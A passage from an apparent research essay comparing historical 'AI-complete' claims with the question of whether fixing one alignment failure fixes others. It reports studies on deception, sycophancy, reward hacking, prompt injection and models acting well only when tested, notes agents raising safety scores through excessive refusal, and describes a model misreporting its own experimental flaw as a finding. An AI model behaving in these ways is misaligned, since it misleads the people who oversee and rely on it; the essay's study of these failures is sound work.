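Another way to test the claim is to fix one fault and look for changes in the others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), reward hacking and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the agents proposed and tried training methods, then built on whatever raised the model's scores on several tests. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

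These runs don't show whether repairing one failure helped or harmed the others, because each run measured only the failure being repaired and the model's general ability. In a side experiment, agents worked on prompt injection using a single test as a guide. Their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one on that test. It closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection test and made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent). A repair that doesn't carry over to another test of the same failure is unlikely to carry over to a different failure.

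Chen and colleagues then ran a week-long search on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and scored a somewhat different list of ten failures together. All ten improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and 141 of 227 on the larger. Fixing some failures rarely made others much worse. Helping people with harmful acts was the failure that worsened most often, in 135 attempts on the smaller model and 51 on the larger, but the change was nearly always too small to be significant.

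The improvements were also uneven. The best acceptable version of the smaller model closed 54 percent of the gap on sexual content but 9 percent on help with harmful acts. Because the agents were trying to fix all ten failures at once, the result shows that the failures can be reduced together, which is a much weaker claim than that fixing one would fix the rest.

Safety conflicted mainly with helpfulness. The agents could get much higher safety scores by making the model refuse harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected versions that refused noticeably more of these requests than the original model did. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of 90 on the larger.

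Training that reduces one fault can also make another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven ways of training a model to respond consistently, for example when a question is reworded. They used 108 models, each deliberately given one of four faults. The most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75 percent. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Africa and Mani think this kind of training removes faults that a model shows erratically and strengthens those it shows reliably.

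### Whether the links would last in more capable models

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The links between traits could strengthen or weaken as models improve, and some evidence supports each possibility.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.90 when the training data was medical. If good behavior spreads in the same way, larger models might also pick up more good habits from narrow training, though Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test that.

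On the other hand, if the links come from characters that a model learned by reading, later training could weaken them. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final stages of training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave somewhat worse in situations that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. The kind of document the model had read made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests.

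A more capable model might also notice that it is being tested and behave well only then. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly checked for this by including 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. Their model beat the ordinary one on 14 of the 16, but by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. Good traits may therefore spread less in everyday use than most of the tests suggest.

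## What became of the tasks once called AI-complete

AI researchers claimed that solving one part of AI would solve all of it long before anyone said the same about alignment, so the older claim can now be checked against what happened. In a 1992 encyclopedia of AI, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro called several research areas AI-complete, including language understanding, vision, problem solving and knowledge representation. He thought that solving any of them would amount to producing a generally intelligent program. The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, which gave similar examples, already reported in 1993 that every attempt to solve such problems had failed.

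Machines now do much of what was once called AI-complete. Whether that refutes the claims of AI-completeness depends on how the machines did it and what else they could do.

### Translation and the box in the pen

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings but doesn't give the sizes of the objects. He concluded that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and dismissed that idea as a fantasy. Half a century later, the Alignment Forum's *AI-complete* page gave much the same reason for calling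 machine translation AI-complete.

Engineers made translation useful without meeting Bar-Hillel's standard. Programs in the 1990s and 2000s chose words using statistics from human translations, and in 2016 Google began moving its service to neural networks trained on such translations. People relied on these systems every day, although the systems still handled sentences like Bar-Hillel's badly. In 2021 two researchers tested translation systems on sentences such as "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made." The German word for "shovel" is feminine and the one for "rake" is masculine, so a translator has to work out which tool was badly made to choose the right pronoun for "it". The systems did poorly, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

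Large language models have since closed most of that gap, after training on far more text than any encyclopedia contains. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but wrong that nobody could supply it to a machine. His example sentence is no longer a fair test of these models, because their training data includes many discussions of it.

### Photographs and distorted words

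In 2015 neural networks began to sort photographs into 1,000 categories with fewer mistakes than a practiced person, who had gotten about 5 percent wrong. But these networks did nothing else. One that could tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog could not judge whether the dog in a picture was about to bite. The networks fell well short of the Jargon File's standard of seeing as well as a human does.

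Von Ahn and colleagues, who based CAPTCHAs on problems such as reading distorted words, had made a smaller claim than Shapiro's. They argued that either the test would keep bots out or someone would solve a useful AI problem by writing a program that passed it. In 2014 Google researchers reported that a neural network they had designed to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest of the company's distorted-text puzzles with 99.8 percent accuracy. The network solved a useful problem, as von Ahn and colleagues had said such a program would, but it solved nothing larger. Websites have since turned to picture puzzles and checks on how visitors behave, and programs get past many of those too.

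### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense around 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. One question describes a trophy that won't fit in a suitcase "because it is too large" and asks which one is too large. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in a 1972 thesis.

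The pairs prevent a program from scoring well with a simple trick, such as always picking the noun closest to the pronoun. A program that did this would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it would average 50 percent if the examiners chose one of the two at random. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

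The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program with near-human accuracy, and withdrew the prize in 2018 because nobody had won it, according to Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*. The only contest, in 2016, had six entrants, and the best of them got 58 percent. The next three years went very differently. These are results on a standard set of 273 sentences:

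| Date | Correct | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 156 | 57.1% | Rules, with facts found by searching |
| 2018 | 174 | 63.7% | A language model built for the purpose |
| May 2019 | 198 | 72.5% | A general language model, BERT, trained further on similar puzzles |
| November 2019 | 246 | 90.1% | A later model, RoBERTa, trained further on a much larger set of puzzles |

People got 92.1 percent right in a study that used 143 of the sentences. Nuance gave up about a year before a program came close to that score.

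Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the challenge's creators, concluded that the programs had passed it without acquiring common sense. Thirty-seven of the 273 sentences turned out to be solvable by word association. For example, roofs are "repaired" more often than trees are. When other researchers corrected for such flaws and for lax scoring, existing models' accuracy dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice from a list.

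Several people had predicted this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that the challenge would attract engineers with clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5 percent system.

The challenge also shows what happened to knowledge representation, the field on Shapiro's list concerned with writing down facts and rules in a form that programs could reason with. One reasoning program solved 84.2 percent of the sentences when people translated them into its notation and supplied the background facts by hand. The program solved fewer than half when software did the translating. The models that eventually succeeded skipped this step because they had learned what they needed from text.

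Some evidence also suggests that the episode was not entirely a trick. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 88.3 percent in 2020 without extra training on such puzzles. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the main critical study covered only models with that training. The 2019 results show that a program can pass without common sense, but they don't show that a general model lacks common sense if it passes.

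### The Turing test

Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete assumes that the judge can ask anything and will get the answer a person would give. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes to message two partners at once, a person and an AI system, and then chose which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games that counted. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

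| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 185 of 254 games, so it passed by the usual standard. The result held among undergraduates too, although they could ask each other about places on their campus.

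The persona was a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture, who mostly replied in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, which suited this character. When judges decided a partner was human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons.

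Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete fails if the machine only has to imitate an ordinary person. GPT-4.5 passed the test by imitating someone who didn't know much, so its success is weak evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems and whether it can replace a person without anyone noticing. They suggest that longer conversations and expert judges would make the test harder.

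### Programming and the rest of a job

Yampolskiy called programming AI-hard, and he counted meeting unstated requirements as part of programming. By 2026 some professionals thought AI models could do the job. The newsletter Latent Space tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks, using more than 20 billion tokens, and described it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

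AI models' programming skill has still not improved in step with their other skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index kept by the research group Epoch AI, but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gap was wider for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a November test of 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad at software engineering".

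Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's work, judging them by the standards it applies to people. For the October 2026 version, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an employee who submitted such work would have to redo it.

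One mistake was the kind Yampolskiy had in mind. GPT-6 Astra was running a trial experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Nobody had told it to leave the models enough room to answer, but a competent researcher would have known to do so.

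*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met the standard on any task in the November version. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's general index. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

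These tests are strong evidence that a model can translate, read images, write code and pass for human without being able to do an ordinary research job. But they are somewhat biased toward tasks that models still fail, because Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the October version that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. They also come from a single small organization. The Remote Labor Index gives a broader picture, using paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The best AI agent did 2.5 percent of its projects to a professional's standard when the index first came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

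### Whether the claims failed

The simplest verdict is that the claims were wrong, because machines did the tasks without general intelligence. In the newsletter AGI Friday, its author admits to having been "profoundly wrong" in expecting that feats like those of recent models would require artificial general intelligence (AGI). By the author's definition, AGI will completely upend everyone's lives, which today's models haven't done. Others think AGI has arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Latent Space.

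That dispute matters less than it seems, because the best counterexamples are older systems. Nobody attributes general intelligence to the network that read distorted words in 2014, the one that sorted photographs in 2015, or the programs that worked out what pronouns referred to in 2019.

A defender of the old claims can answer that those programs only passed tests, and that seeing as well as a human means understanding any scene, which no photo sorter did. This is fair, but the same reply can be used to dismiss any counterevidence. If a program must have general intelligence to count as having really solved the task, then the task is AI-complete by definition. Armstrong's strong version of corrigibility has the same weakness, because it already includes knowledge of what people should ideally value.

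The better defense is that many of the tasks were eventually solved together. Chess and Go programs each play their own game, but a single language model can now translate, describe photographs, write programs, solve Winograd sentences and hold a conversation. We would expect something like this if Shapiro's view were right. Work on translation also contributed to the other tasks. In 2017 a group at Google designed the transformer, a type of neural network, to improve translation, and nearly all large language models since then have used some version of it.

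Even so, this doesn't show that translation is equivalent to the other tasks. A reduction requires any solution to translation to lead to solutions to the rest, and the statistical translators of the 2000s did not. The 2017 translator supplied a design, but getting from there to the models of 2026 took nine years and enormous amounts of text and computing power. We can't say whether that overhead is acceptable, because nobody who called translation AI-complete set a limit on it.

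A shared cause, the training data, better explains the joint success. People write about nearly everything they do, so a model trained to predict text learns translation, programming and small talk at the same time. A method that used other data could separate these tasks again. The early successes did come separately, over several years and in different systems.

The claim that solving one of these tasks would solve the rest was mostly wrong. The claim that doing them very well takes broad knowledge has held up, but broad knowledge turned out to fall short of general intelligence and to be easier to achieve.

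### How far the record applies to alignment

The arguments for alignment-completeness resemble Bar-Hillel's. He showed that a machine translator sometimes needs to know the size of a pen and concluded that it needs an encyclopedia. Yudkowsky showed that an Oracle AI sometimes needs to know which side effects people would mind and concluded that it needs full coverage of their values. Each example shows that some of the knowledge is necessary. Concluding that all of it is necessary requires guessing how many such examples there are and whether an easier method exists, and AI researchers have often guessed wrong. One reason, according to Kocijan and colleagues, is that people assume a machine must do a task the way they would.

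The history of these tasks is a reason to doubt unproven claims that building a corrigible or honest AI requires solving all of alignment. It is an equally good reason to doubt that building one would solve the rest of alignment. The designers of the Winograd challenge had hoped that a program that passed would have common sense and could also act intelligently, but the first result was a program that resolved pronouns.

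The list of failed claims is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The tasks weren't independent trials, since neural networks solved most of them and the same language models solved several. Commentators also more readily remember the tasks machines have mastered than those they haven't, such as running a household.

Alignment also differs from translation because an AI could know everything about human values and still not act on them. Translation systems lacked knowledge, and once they had it they used it, because a system that knows which pen is meant has no reason to pick the wrong one. Text supplied the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought unobtainable, and it may supply much of the knowledge of values that Yudkowsky thought an Oracle AI would need, but there is no similar precedent for easily giving an AI the motivation to act on those values.

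The Winograd challenge is most useful as a warning about tests. Its designers never gave a solid argument that passing would show common sense, and they say people who propose such proxy tests rarely do. They considered asking programs to explain their answers but left this out because they had no clear way to grade explanations. People who design tests of an AI's honesty or corrigibility face the same temptation to measure whatever is easy to score.

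Passing a test can lose almost all its value as evidence when developers tune their methods to that test, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new training method makes a model honest in general. A model that is honest in general passes their test 95 percent of the time, and a model that isn't passes 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is honest in general rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.08), or about 70 percent. Now suppose the developers have spent months adjusting their methods to raise scores on this test, so that a model that isn't honest in general passes 80 percent of the time. A pass then raises the chance only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or about 23 percent. Chen and colleagues' agents ran into this problem when they worked on prompt injection with a single test as their guide, and their best method barely improved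 scores on a second test of the same failure.

Believing in completeness would make the mistake worse. Someone who thinks honesty is alignment-complete will take a good honesty score as progress on all of alignment, and may stop checking the other properties separately.

Mistakes on AI-complete tasks were also easy to notice. A translation that puts the toy box inside a writing pen is obviously wrong, but a model that answers honestly in tests and hides something important elsewhere gives no such sign. The Turing test is the closest precedent, because GPT-4.5 passed it by following instructions to conceal what it was and how much it knew, and the judges who mistook it for the human didn't know until they were told.

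Developers increasingly hope to have AI systems do alignment research, where an early success could mislead people even if no model intends to deceive them. GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery, and Epoch found that models prefer their own work to better work by people. A model with both habits could run a faulty test of honesty, report that the problem was solved and rate its own report highly. Someone else would have to find the flaw, as Epoch's staff did with the output limit.
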